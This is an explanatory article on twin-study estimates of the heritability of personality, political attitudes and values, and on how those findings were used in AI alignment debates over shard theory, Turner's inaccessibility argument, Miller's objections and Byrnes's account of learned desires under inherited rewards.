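# Heritability of personality and values in debates over how minds acquire goals

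## What twin studies measure, and what they find about personality and values

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population at one time, that is associated with genetic differences between its members. It is roughly 40 to 50 percent for personality and around a third for many political attitudes. Growing up in the same home usually explains much less of the variation among adults. Psychologists have argued about these findings for decades. More recently, the findings have also become evidence in a dispute about where a mind's goals come from. This dispute is within AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

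Genes could supply people's goals nearly finished, parents, schools and friends could teach them, or people could learn them under built-in rewards, an idea borrowed from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that whatever preceded a high score becomes more likely. The reward function is the rule that decides which events or thoughts earn reinforcement, and it is different from a goal. For example, a rule that rewards sweetness contains nothing about bakeries, but a learner who keeps finding sweetness in one bakery may well end up wanting to go there.

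Twin studies bear on this question only indirectly, because what they measure is differences between people.

### A ratio of variances

Variance is the average squared distance of individual scores from the mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry starts from the simplest model, in which total variance equals genetic plus environmental variance. Heritability is then genetic variance divided by total variance. If scores on a questionnaire have a variance of 100, and genetic differences account for 40 of it, heritability is 0.40. Population geneticists keep this ratio but add terms to the model, such as one for genes whose effects depend on the environment.

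Because heritability is a ratio, it can differ from what people ordinarily mean by "inherited." In *Heritability: Five Battles*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of arms. Genes build arms, yet the number of arms a person has is hardly heritable, since nearly everyone has two and most exceptions come from accidents. Divorce is heritable, even though there is no gene "for" it and a society without marriage would have no divorce, because genes affect personality and looks, which affect whether marriages last. Byrnes also imagines aliens killing half of the US population at random. The heritability of lifespan would drop at once, though no survivor's genes had changed, because the killings would add a large source of variation unrelated to genes.

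### From two correlations to three shares

Identical (monozygotic, MZ) twins have essentially the same DNA. Fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, as ordinary siblings do. Researchers measure a trait in many pairs of both sorts and compute two correlations, rMZ and rDZ. The standard model divides the variance into shares that sum to 1:

- A is the additive genetic share, from gene variants whose effects simply sum.
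- C is the shared environment, whatever non-genetic influence makes people raised in the same home more alike.
- E is the non-shared environment, everything else that makes people raised together differ, including chance and measurement error.

Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. So:

rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtract rDZ from rMZ and C cancels, leaving A/2. The rest follows by substitution:

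heritability: A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

shared environment: C = 2rDZ − rMZ

non-shared environment: E = 1 − rMZ

Say identical twins correlate at 0.50 on an extraversion scale and fraternal twins at 0.25. Heritability is 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50, shared environment is 2 × 0.25 − 0.50 = 0, and non-shared environment is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. Now raise the fraternal correlation to 0.40 and leave the identical twins as they were. Heritability falls to 0.20 and shared environment climbs to 0.30. Everything hangs on how far fraternal twins lag behind identical ones. (If they lag so far that rDZ is less than half of rMZ, C comes out negative, which usually points to non-additive genetic effects, those that depend on which other variants a person has.)

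The derivation assumes that shared environment (C) makes identical and fraternal twins similar to the same degree. Critics of twin studies have attacked this equal-environments assumption more than any other. Parents may dress identical twins alike, teachers may confuse them, and they may spend more time together. If that makes them more similar, the formula counts the extra similarity as genetic. Shultziner (2013), in *Genes and Politics*, makes a version of this argument against twin studies of political traits. He argues that the same conditions affect identical twins more similarly, so their likeness cannot show whether those traits have a genetic basis, and that the content of that likeness remains completely malleable.

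Byrnes points out that the equal-environments assumption can hold even when identical twins are treated alike because of their genes. Suppose strong-willed children provoke stricter parenting, and identical twins, being equally strong-willed, get equally strict parents. The strictness is then a path by which genes have their effect, and heritability includes such paths. The assumption fails if twins are treated alike because they are identical twins. A few studies have tested this by looking at twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. Eric Turkheimer, a leading behavior geneticist whose book Byrnes quotes, judges that such tests make the assumption "at least reasonable", but advises readers not to obsess over the second decimal place of heritability estimates.

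Twins raised in different homes offer another check. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* cites a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, in the same range as estimates from twins raised together. Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) observe in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* that to explain this away, a critic would have to suppose that adoption agencies place identical twins in more similar homes than fraternal twins. In *Not by Twins Alone* (2010), Hatemi and colleagues also studied twins' family members and still found genetic influence on political attitudes. The objection probably lowers the estimates somewhat, but it is hard to see how it could reduce them to zero. Shultziner's point about malleable content still holds, since a trait can be heritable and get its content from the surrounding society.

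Adoption studies separate the effects of genes and home more directly than twin studies do. Adopted children share a home with their adoptive family and genes with their biological one, so their similarity to adoptive siblings measures the effect of shared environment without any assumption about how people treat identical twins. For adult personality, these studies often find an effect near zero. Byrnes concludes that knowing whether adoptive parents divorced does little to help predict how neurotic their adopted child will be as an adult. The samples come mostly from developed countries and seldom include severe poverty, so they can't rule out large effects from very bad homes.

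There are exceptions within the normal range too. *It Runs in the Family*, a study of Swedish adoptees, found that adoptive parents strongly affected whether their children ran for political office. This is hard to reconcile with twin studies of political participation, which find almost no effect of shared environment. The designs differ, since this sort of adoption study tracks what passes from parent to child, while a twin study divides up all the variation. But running for office is something a parent can model, and the result is a reason not to treat "the home explains nothing" as a general truth.

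### Personality

By 2000 the results were consistent enough for Turkheimer to state them as laws in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean*. The laws were that all human behavioral traits are heritable, that being raised in the same family has a smaller effect than genes do, and that a substantial part of the variation in complex traits comes from neither genes nor the shared family environment. They summarize what studies had found, and Turkheimer declined to defend them against the many possible exceptions.

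"Non-shared environment" is the unexplained part of the variation, and it includes more than friends and teachers. Turkheimer put it at around half of the differences among siblings. But in a review of 43 studies that related measured differences in siblings' environments to how the siblings turned out, those differences explained a median of under 2 percent of the variance. Turkheimer thinks events do matter but have no systematic effect, so the same event can affect different children in different ways. The unexplained part also includes measurement error and biological noise, and even identical twins differ by a few hundred new mutations.

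*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. The meta-analysis covers 17,804 traits, from blood pressure to religion, and 14.6 million twin pairs, or 2.2 million after correcting for studies that reported several traits on the same twins. The average reported heritability was 0.49, and the average estimate for shared environment was 0.17. No trait had a weighted heritability of zero.

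Applying the formulas to the pooled correlations (0.64 for identical twins, 0.34 for fraternal) gives a different split, with heritability at 0.60 and shared environment at 0.04. Polderman and colleagues attribute the difference to how researchers choose their models. Researchers tend to look at their correlations first and then choose between a model with shared environment and one with non-additive genetic effects, which biases the reported heritabilities downward. South America, Africa and Asia together supplied under 6 percent of the data, so the results mostly describe people in rich Western countries.

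For temperament and personality, the pooled correlations were 0.47 and 0.23, almost exactly the two-to-one ratio of the worked example. *Heritability of personality* (2015), a meta-analysis that identified 134 studies and kept 62 independent results from more than 100,000 people, estimated heritability at 0.40 overall. The estimate did not differ significantly by personality model or by sex. However, it combines study designs that gave very different results, with an average of 0.47 in twin studies and only 0.22 in family and adoption studies. Non-additive genetic effects could produce such a gap, since identical twins share them fully and other relatives mostly don't.

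The estimated effect of the shared home environment is above zero on some scales. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* examined 831 twin pairs and found no shared-environment effect on three of the four temperament scales. The estimates were 0.22 for self-directedness and 0.21 for cooperativeness, which the same questionnaire classes as character and which are closer to what most people would call values. The intervals around both estimates are wide, from 0.04 to nearly 0.40.

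### Values, politics and religion

The best-known data on political attitudes come from Virginia. Alford, Funk and Hibbing analyzed adult twins' responses to 28 short phrases, such as "death penalty" and "foreign aid". About 4,400 pairs had said whether they agreed, disagreed or were unsure about each one. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on all 28, and heritability ranged from 0.18 to 0.41. The table compares some of these figures with the pooled results for personality and for what Polderman and colleagues call social values, with the formulas applied to their pooled correlations.

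| Trait | rMZ | rDZ | Heritability | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament and personality (Polderman and colleagues) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
| Mean of 28 political attitudes (Alford, Funk and Hibbing) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Pacifism (same study) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.66 |
| School prayer (same study) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
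| Abortion (same study) | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Social values (Polderman and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Attitudes are clearly heritable, but less so than personality, and the home influences them more. Shared environment outweighed heritability on four of the 28 items: abortion, gay rights, unmarried couples living together, and "liberals". Three of these concern sex and family life, where parents with strong views tend to make them known. The heritability estimate for social values is lower still, but it is also the least certain. The fraternal correlation has a standard error of 0.06, and doubling the difference between the identical and fraternal correlations doubles the uncertainty, so a true heritability of 0.30 would fit the data well enough.

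These shared-environment figures may be too high because people tend to marry others who share their politics. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. When parents resemble each other genetically, their fraternal twins share more than half of the genetic variants that influence these values. This raises rDZ, and the formula attributes the extra similarity to the shared environment.

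Kandler and colleagues addressed this by adding parents and non-twin siblings to the model, in a sample of 1,440 German twin families. Earlier work, mostly on twins alone, had put the genetic share of right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for order, convention and collective security) at 30 to 50 percent and the shared environment at 10 to 30 percent. In the fuller model the genetic share remained substantial, but parents also had a substantial non-genetic influence on their children. They also found that authoritarian parents tend to pass on genes that contribute to authoritarianism and provide a home that encourages it. The role of the home differs even between ideological traits, since neither parental effect was significant for social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups.

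There is less research on personal values, which psychologists usually classify using Shalom Schwartz's scheme. It contrasts self-transcendence (caring for others) with self-enhancement (achievement and power), and openness to change with conservation. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all published twin studies of these values. In most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 percent, and shared environment generally had a weaker influence. This range overstates genetic influence because it excludes all non-significant estimates.

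Some of the samples are small, too. Knafo and Spinath studied 271 German twin pairs aged 7 to 11 in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, and Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam studied 174 Israeli pairs aged seven in *Values in Middle Childhood*. With 174 pairs split evenly between identical and fraternal, and correlations of 0.50 and 0.25, the standard error on heritability is about 0.26. A study of that size can suggest that genes matter, but it is too small to measure how much.

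Studies also find that moral and prosocial dispositions are partly heritable. A 1986 study that Alford, Funk and Hibbing cite attributed about half of the variance in altruism to genes and none to the shared family environment. *The winding roads to adulthood* put the heritability of environmental concern among emerging adults at 0.53. In *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) found that political personality shares genetic influences with interpersonal trust and altruism.

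In the studies of religion that Alford, Funk and Hibbing review, genes did more than parents' views to shape how often people attended services, whether they believed in heaven and how far they accepted church authority. Which church they belonged to, however, depended almost entirely on upbringing. This distinction between affiliation and other aspects of religion isn't absolute, since Polderman and colleagues list religion and spirituality among the traits whose twin correlations point to a substantial shared environment.

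Party identification follows much the same pattern as church affiliation. Hatemi, Alford and colleagues (2009), in *Is There a "Party" in your genes?*, found that genes had little if any influence on which American party people identified with, but a large influence on how strongly they identified with it.

In *The Importance of Context in the Genetic Transmission of U.S. Party Identification*, Fazekas and Littvay found that party identification was heritable among twins in Minnesota around the 2008 election, in contrast to results from the late 1980s. They attribute the change to polarization. Once the parties had sorted themselves by ideology, a heritable leaning toward conservatism or liberalism became a leaning toward one party, and in the Minnesota sample party and ideology did share genetic influences. This would not require any change in the gene pool. The comparison is imperfect because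 the samples come from different places as well as different decades, but it is about as good an illustration as the field offers of why a heritability estimate applies only to a particular population at a particular time.

### How the figures change with age

Polderman and colleagues found that, averaged across all traits, identical and fraternal twins grow less alike after adolescence, and estimates of heritability and shared environment both decline. But the heritability of intelligence rises steeply from childhood to adulthood. The heritability of personality falls slightly with age, according to a 2014 meta-analysis of 24 longitudinal studies by Daniel Briley and Elliot Tucker-Drob.

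For a long time, genetic influence on political attitudes seemed to increase with age, as it does for intelligence, but more sharply. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a study of twins aged 9 to 75 in which differences in conservatism showed no sign of genetic influence before age 20. After 20, identical twins were significantly more alike than fraternal twins. The usual explanation is that young people who leave home begin to choose friends and news sources that suit their dispositions, which allows small inherited leanings to grow.

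Kandler and colleagues expected the genetic share of differences in authoritarianism and social dominance to rise with age, but they found no significant change across twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. For authoritarianism, an environmental influence that only twins share did grow, from unimportant at 15 to significant in the adults. Each scale had just four questions and modest reliability, so the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in the genetic share. The results still count against the view that the influence of a shared upbringing simply fades once people leave home.

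## Whether heritable values refute shard theory

In September 2022 Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), proposed shard theory, an account of how people come to want things. In this account, genes supply fairly crude reward circuits, and people learn their values under those rewards. A month later the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that behavior genetics had already shown a key assumption of the theory to be wrong. He reasoned that if political and religious values are heritable, genes must do much more than supply a few basic rewards. Whether he was right depends on what shard theory rules out, and it rules out less than its summary suggests.

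### From a taste of sugar to a liking for juice

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, starts out locally random, so most of its circuits have to be learned. It learns partly by self-supervised prediction, guessing the next sensory input and adjusting when the guess is wrong. It also learns by reinforcement, and genes hard-code the circuits that supply the reward. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Pope compared this to how developers train language models, with a lot of text prediction and then a little reinforcement learning to steer the result.

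Their main example is a baby who comes to like juice. Genes build a circuit that releases reward when the baby tastes sugar. At first the baby flails, and sometimes this brings juice to its mouth. The sugar triggers reward, and the brain strengthens whatever activity led up to it, such as reaching while a juice pouch is in view, a step researchers call credit assignment. After enough repetitions, seeing a pouch is enough to make the baby reach. Meanwhile, the baby is building a model of the world through predictive learning, and in that model a pouch still exists when it is out of sight. Once the reinforced circuits can use the model, the baby can turn around for a pouch behind it, and an older child can plan a trip to the kitchen.

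The circuits that favor plans with juice in them make up a "juice shard". Other shards favor other plans, and Pope and Turner compare decision-making to bidding. Social values can form in the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile triggering reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

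In shard theory, a value is any learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those that reinforced it. Wanting the juice on the table and caring about a friend are both values in this sense. Byrnes has often complained about this usage and prefers "desires". The complaint matters here because twin researchers measure something much broader. Nobody thinks there is a gene for wanting one particular pouch of juice, but a conservatism score combines many particular likes and dislikes.

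Pope and Turner's theory also allows genes to influence values. Genes specify the reward circuits, the overall layout of the brain and the settings that control how each region learns. Two children whose reward circuits respond slightly differently to sugar could therefore grow up in the same home and want juice to different degrees.

### Why genes might be unable to point at a concept

Turner had argued in July 2022 that genes can't do much more than this, starting from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a system that values trees, and the system will learn a good concept of a tree during training. They want to write code in advance that reads off how many trees the system believes there are. But before training the system has no tree concept, and nobody knows which parts of the network will encode it. Turner calls such a concept inaccessible.

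He thinks genes face the same obstacle in the brain. His example is the fear of death:

1. Death is a concept that people learn, and they store it in the cortex.
2. Because the cortex starts out locally random, nobody can predict which neurons will encode the concept. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
3. To hard-code a circuit that responds to a concept, genes would have to connect it to the neurons that encode the concept.
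4. So genes can't build a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and at no other time, and they can't make people afraid of death by that route.

The retinal cells that send signals to the brain, by contrast, are in a predictable place, so genes could connect a crude detector of cute faces to them, and the detector could trigger reward. If Turner is right, genes could not hardwire similar detectors for thinking about one's family, noticing a sunk cost or believing that someone has higher status. He doesn't deny that genes influence all of these. Similarly, engineers who choose a training method and a dataset indirectly determine the whole trained network, but they still can't locate its concept of a tree.

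One could answer the argument by supposing that concepts form in predictable places. Edge detectors form in the first visual area of the cortex and shape detectors usually form somewhere beyond it, so perhaps the concept of a person always forms in the same position relative to both. Turner responds by pointing to people who are blind from birth. Their cortex divides up its work very differently, so a circuit connected to the usual place would miss their concept of a person. If people cared about each other because of that circuit, people blind from birth would care less, and they don't. One commenter replied that this isn't decisive, because neuroscientists know too little about how the brain's layout relates to what it computes. That seems fair, although it gives no reason to believe that concepts form in predictable places.

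Turner concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

- The problem has a solution that AI developers could use, and natural selection found it.
- Natural selection solved it in some way that developers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly address the vast majority of interesting thoughts and concepts.

He argued that genes cannot do it, and he gave less than a 4 percent chance that natural selection had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people.

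### Finding a concept by correlation

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and machine learning, thinks natural selection has solved this problem repeatedly, and that imprinting shows how. A newly hatched chick has innate circuitry that detects something large, nearby and moving, which is nearly always a parent. The chick is also learning what its parent looks like. Because the crude signal and the learned representation tend to be active together, the brain can connect them, and the learned representation eventually takes over from the crude signal. Cannell calls this proxy matching. A chick that meets a human or a glider at the critical time may follow that instead, which is the kind of failure this mechanism would predict. He extends the idea to sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy, with innate detectors for things like body shape, gaze and tone of voice.

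Another critic proposed that genes could specify a concept through examples. If they encoded the equivalent of a few pictures of trees, the brain could find whichever neuron responded to them most. Genes might specify the concept of death similarly, through things associated with it such as illness, unconsciousness and the loss of power to act. Pope doubted this, because cultures understand death differently and adults often have to explain to children that it isn't a long sleep.

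Turner replied that the imprinting examples rely on things an animal can directly sense, which he had always allowed. The disagreement is partly about wording, but also about how imprinting works. If the innate detector only triggers reward, and reinforcement learning then produces a wish to stay near the parent, imprinting fits shard theory very well. If the detector becomes attached to the learned concept itself, so that just thinking of the parent activates innate circuitry, then genes can access a learned concept, though imprecisely. The behavior of chicks doesn't obviously show which of these happens. But the second possibility weakens the third step of the argument, since a reliable correlation could substitute for a known location.

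The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection, pointing out that animals had elaborate chemical controls for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. He argued that if the cortex learns to predict the body's internal state along with everything else, the thought of a threatening person with a weapon will activate the old fear system without genes having to locate the thought. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the mechanism reaches abstract concepts.

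### Miller's arguments and the replies to them

Miller accepts that even blank-slate theories allow for some innate rewards, such as the taste of sugar. He objects that Pope and Turner allow for too few, and he gives several separate arguments for this.

His main evidence is that abstract values are heritable. He lists studies of moral, political, religious and economic values, and stresses that the shared family environment explains little of the variance in many of them. Pope replied that he roughly expected genes to explain about half of the variance in any given trait, including values. He described shard theory as a claim about how genes influence values. In his view, it doesn't strongly predict any level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism.

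Turner had already answered a similar objection from a reader, who noted that political attitudes are heritable even though no brain contains a hard-coded "Democrat" or "Republican". He compared them to mathematical ability, which is also heritable but which genes probably don't hard-code, since our ancestors faced little selection for it. People might instead inherit better learning settings in the regions that usually end up doing mathematics. Machine learning engineers choose such settings, called hyperparameters, before training begins. They include the size of each adjustment to the network, and a small change can make a network learn a task much better or worse. Turner also suggested that genes might alter how neurons in those regions randomly connect at the start. He expects similar explanations for the heritability of biases.

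Genes can also affect a value indirectly, through other traits or through what people experience, much as they affect divorce, and a twin study can't tell these routes apart. Miller also counts culture as part of the shared family environment, which further weakens his point about the home. Twin studies usually draw their twins from a single culture, so any effect that culture has on everyone in the sample changes the average, not the differences between people.

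Miller also objected that heritability often rises with age. He took shard theory to imply that it should fall, because genes would have most of their effect before birth and experience would shape people afterward. He added that some heritable values, such as mate preferences and attitudes to parenting, don't appear until puberty or later. But in shard theory, inherited rewards go on reinforcing behavior throughout life. Turner saw no reason why reward circuits couldn't differ between the sexes or change with age, and Pope had already attributed sexual desire mostly to such a change with age. Byrnes even expects heritability to rise, because people need time to find the ways of living that suit their innate rewards. The pattern is also not general enough to support Miller's argument fully, since the heritability of personality doesn't rise with age.

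The brain-imaging evidence is a more direct challenge because it concerns the cortex itself. Miller cites research from the Human Connectome Project, which maps the connections in living brains. This research found genetic influence across all brain areas. In one study of connections among 39 regions of the cortex, genes mattered more than the shared family environment. Other studies found heritable differences in white matter, in how the brain moves between patterns of activity, and in myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibers. The Allen Human Brain Atlas, a map of where genes are active, shows that over 80 percent of genes are active in at least one of the 190 brain structures it covers. Miller concluded that the myelin findings flatly contradict the assumption that people learn most of their brain circuits from scratch.

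Most of the reply depends on the word "locally". Byrnes compares the cortex to a convolutional neural network, a design often used to recognize images. Before training, the network already has much of its structure, since each layer feeds into the next and the design treats nearby pixels as related. But its connection strengths are random and it can't recognize anything. A cortex could likewise have a heritable wiring plan and still need to learn all of its content. Brain scans can't resolve this, because each point in a typical scan averages over many thousands of neurons. Turner similarly argued that genes can influence which areas get more myelin without hard-coding how to recognize a dog. Pope told Filan that the genome specifies how the cortex is structured at birth, but that this structure mostly stores little information about behavior.

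This reply preserves the assumption but weakens it. An inherited wiring plan could bias a region toward learning some patterns over others. Nobody in the exchange established how strong those biases might be. If they were strong enough, "learned from scratch" would be a misleading description even if every synapse started out random.

Miller's evidence from other animals supports his case less. He cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 476 heritability estimates from 101 publications, covering 11 types of behavior such as aggression, exploration and mating. The average heritability was 0.24, and it was as high in invertebrates as in vertebrates. Miller treats these behaviors as expressions of values, since an aggressive animal presumably finds attacking rewarding. That may be so, but shard theory allows for genetic differences in rewards. And if insects, which have no cortex, show about the same heritability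 as mammals, the figure is weak evidence about how far either learns what it wants.

His last argument is against inaccessibility. He wrote that genes never need to "scan" a finished adaptation, because gene variants build slightly different bodies and brains, and the variants that work better spread. If genes could only build what they could first locate, he argued, there would be no spines, hearts or retinas. This misses Turner's point, which is about development within one lifetime. Natural selection can certainly favor animals that avoid dying, but Turner asks what the favored genes then do in a growing brain, where a hard-coded circuit would have to connect to a concept the brain hasn't learned yet. Growing a spine doesn't require genes to find a learned concept. Pope compared the inaccessibility argument to using chemistry to work out how a cell can and can't operate, where the aim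 is to explain something that clearly does work.

Miller answered that the steps by which genes build even a finger are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the difficulty of imagining how genes could encode an abstract fear of death is no evidence that they can't. He also pointed out that animals reliably evolve to deal with predators, mates and kin, and that jumping spiders even have extra eyes that detect predators from behind. Turner replied that these successes would look much the same whether or not genes could access abstract concepts. He imagined a frog that learns to recognize a dangerous undercurrent with no visible sign. Genes might never make frogs fear that current, and a biologist who studied everything frogs do avoid could easily overlook the gap. Real cases like this would be better evidence than heritability is, but Turner's example was hypothetical.

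### How much a genome can hold

Some people in the debate thought that comparing the storage capacity of the genome and the brain was enough to show that the brain must learn most of what it contains. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries at most two bits, so the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, and only a small part of that affects the brain's wiring. Cannell estimates that the synapses of the cortex and cerebellum can store around 10^15 bits, more than 100,000 times as much as the whole genome.

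The count fits Cannell's 2015 universal learning hypothesis, which holds that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, from walking to courtship. In his view, the innate parts are the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. Miller asked how this could account for sex differences or for schizophrenia, which is heritable and often appears in early adulthood. Cannell answered that genetic differences in the innate parts affect what people go on to learn.

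However, the count doesn't rule out a few hundred specific innate motives, which might take up very little of the genome. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, so a small genome could in principle specify a great deal of orderly structure in a brain. It can't specify a pattern so irregular that its shortest description is longer than the genome. Genes therefore can't list an arbitrary strength for every synapse, but Miller says nobody ever claimed that they did.

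Miller also questioned the contrast between innate and learned. Citing the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, he argued that genes do not encode whatever a normal environment reliably supplies. Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the air. Similarly, a child might need experience of objects and people to develop an adaptation that natural selection has shaped in detail. Shard theorists could accept nearly all of this and call the process learning.

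### What was left in dispute, and what has changed

Miller's evidence refutes the view that people are born with blank minds and get their values from family and culture. Pope and Turner didn't hold that view, though Pope admitted that they should have been clearer about it. But their theory can be criticized as incomplete. They described how rewards could produce a value, but they hadn't worked out which inherited rewards or learning settings vary between people, or how that variation would make one person more religious than another. One sympathetic reader made this criticism during the exchange. Because the theory fits almost any level of heritability, twin studies can neither refute nor support it.

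Miller and Turner disagreed somewhat about how much shard theory depended on the assumption of a random cortex. Miller suspected that the theory could do without it. Turner agreed that the account of reinforcement didn't strictly need it, but said he would trust that account less if the assumption were false, because he would begin to wonder how else natural selection had shaped values. Miller was moderately confident that some of the theory's key assumptions conflicted with the data, and had very little idea whether anyone could repair the theory.

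Pope has since extended his account of what values are. He told Filan in 2023 that people's values lie both in which plans come to mind and in how they then rank those plans. For example, someone who wants to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her out, and probably won't think of an explosion that throws her body clear. Pope still took learning from prediction and reward to be the main source of values in both senses.

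Turner has changed his mind more. After a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he estimated an 8 percent chance that genes access several interesting kinds of mental event. In August 2022 he lowered his estimate to 3 percent, partly because of old research that traced chicks' pecking to movements they make inside the egg. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had thought the pecking was innate.

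In October 2024 Turner raised the figure to 30 percent because of gradient routing, a training method that controls which parts of a neural network learn from which data. This lets engineers decide roughly where a capability will form. Turner thinks it is unclear whether genes do anything similar in the cortex. If they do, some concepts could form in places predictable from the genes, and the second step of his argument would fail for those concepts.

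## Steven Byrnes's account: learned desires under inherited rewards

Byrnes agrees with Miller that genes predict adult personality far better than upbringing does, at least across ordinary homes. He also agrees with Pope and Turner that people learn their goals, starting from brain circuits that are random at birth. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he argues that this kind of learning would make personality heritable, because people inherit different reward functions and each person learns over many years to live in a way that suits their own. Someone had once told him that the heritability of personality obviously ruled out such learning.

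### Two parts of the brain

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. He claims that the first group, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes give these parts a layout and learning rules, but their early outputs are useless, perhaps no more than twitches, until learning improves them. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It contains the innate reflexes and the reward function.

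Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to the part of a tax program that attaches one form for California and another for large accounts. Genes have to spell out each rule because there is no general principle to discover. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, reducing fertility and dulling pain. In his view, similar learning machinery produces nut-burying in squirrels and status-seeking in people mainly because their rewards differ.

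Each subsystem needs its own way of processing the senses. Mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Genes couldn't connect that circuit to the visual cortex, for much the same reason Turner gave about the concept of death, so a cruder detector in the brainstem triggers it instead. The Steering Subsystem has no such detector for debt or popularity, so a wish to get out of debt has to come from innate drives combined with learned concepts. But Byrnes holds that every motive, from hunger to wanting to understand the universe, ultimately originates in the Steering Subsystem.

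In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) use this division to explain a result from recent atlases of the mouse brain. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to contain an enormous variety of neurons, with one estimate as high as 1,000 types. But the greatest variety turned out to be in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same cell types with modest local variations.

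Chen and Macosko argue that evolution can enlarge a general learning system by copying its units, but that each innate behavior needs specialized circuitry. To swallow, for example, dozens of muscles must move in a precise sequence, timed to avoid breathing in food. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells deep in the brain caused thirst, itch or nausea in rodents, and case studies in which stimulating the human midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair or shame.

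These findings fit Byrnes's account and make it plausible that genes specify a large and detailed set of drives. But the preprint isn't independent confirmation, since it credits Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and helping with the writing. A count of cell types also can't show whether a circuit starts out random, and a mouse brain atlas can't explain why people differ from one another.

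Some evidence in the preprint points away from the reward function as the source of such differences. Genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is concentrated in certain cells of the cortex and striatum, which belong to the Learning Subsystem. These are illnesses, not values, but the finding suggests that heritable differences between people can begin in that subsystem.

### How learning could make personality heritable

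In Byrnes's account, people repeat the thoughts and actions that their reward function favors, which does not mean that they calculate how to get the most reward over a lifetime. To predict whether Carol will take cocaine, he would ask whether she finds the thought of taking it appealing. That can differ from whether cocaine would reward her, and even from whether she expects it to.

Children learn whatever habits feel best around their parents, and different ones around their friends. As adults they move, change jobs and fall in love, so they try many patterns of thought and behavior at least briefly. Byrnes calls this "shaking the jar". The patterns that suit a person's innate rewards tend to last, even if they were hidden or unappealing in childhood. Identical twins have nearly the same innate rewards, so they should end up with similar personalities even if raised in different homes.

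Byrnes gives the example of Alice, whose innate rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarian ideas. She has a sheltered childhood and never hears an argument for them, so she isn't an authoritarian child. By adulthood she has met many more people and read much more, so she is much more likely to have come across such arguments and found that they resonate with her. Her genes now make more difference to her politics than they did in childhood. This is how Byrnes explains why the heritability of some traits rises with age.

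Byrnes calls this continuous learning, and contrasts it with a story in which children learn certain patterns and then get stuck with them for life. He offers several reasons to prefer continuous learning:

- Parenting can affect how children behave, but these effects fade when the children grow up.
- Attitudes to gay marriage in the United States changed enormously within the lifetimes of people who had grown up with the old ones.
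- Some people have very different personalities with their families and with their friends.

Byrnes has also pointed out that a mouse that has learned to associate a smell with cheese will usually unlearn the association if the cheese stops coming.

The evidence that parental influence fades comes largely from the same twin and adoption studies that Byrnes wants to explain, so it doesn't independently support his explanation. The change in attitudes to gay marriage is better evidence, because it shows that many adults can abandon what they learned as children. However, it shows people changing along with those around them, rather than each finding a way of life that suits their own inherited rewards.

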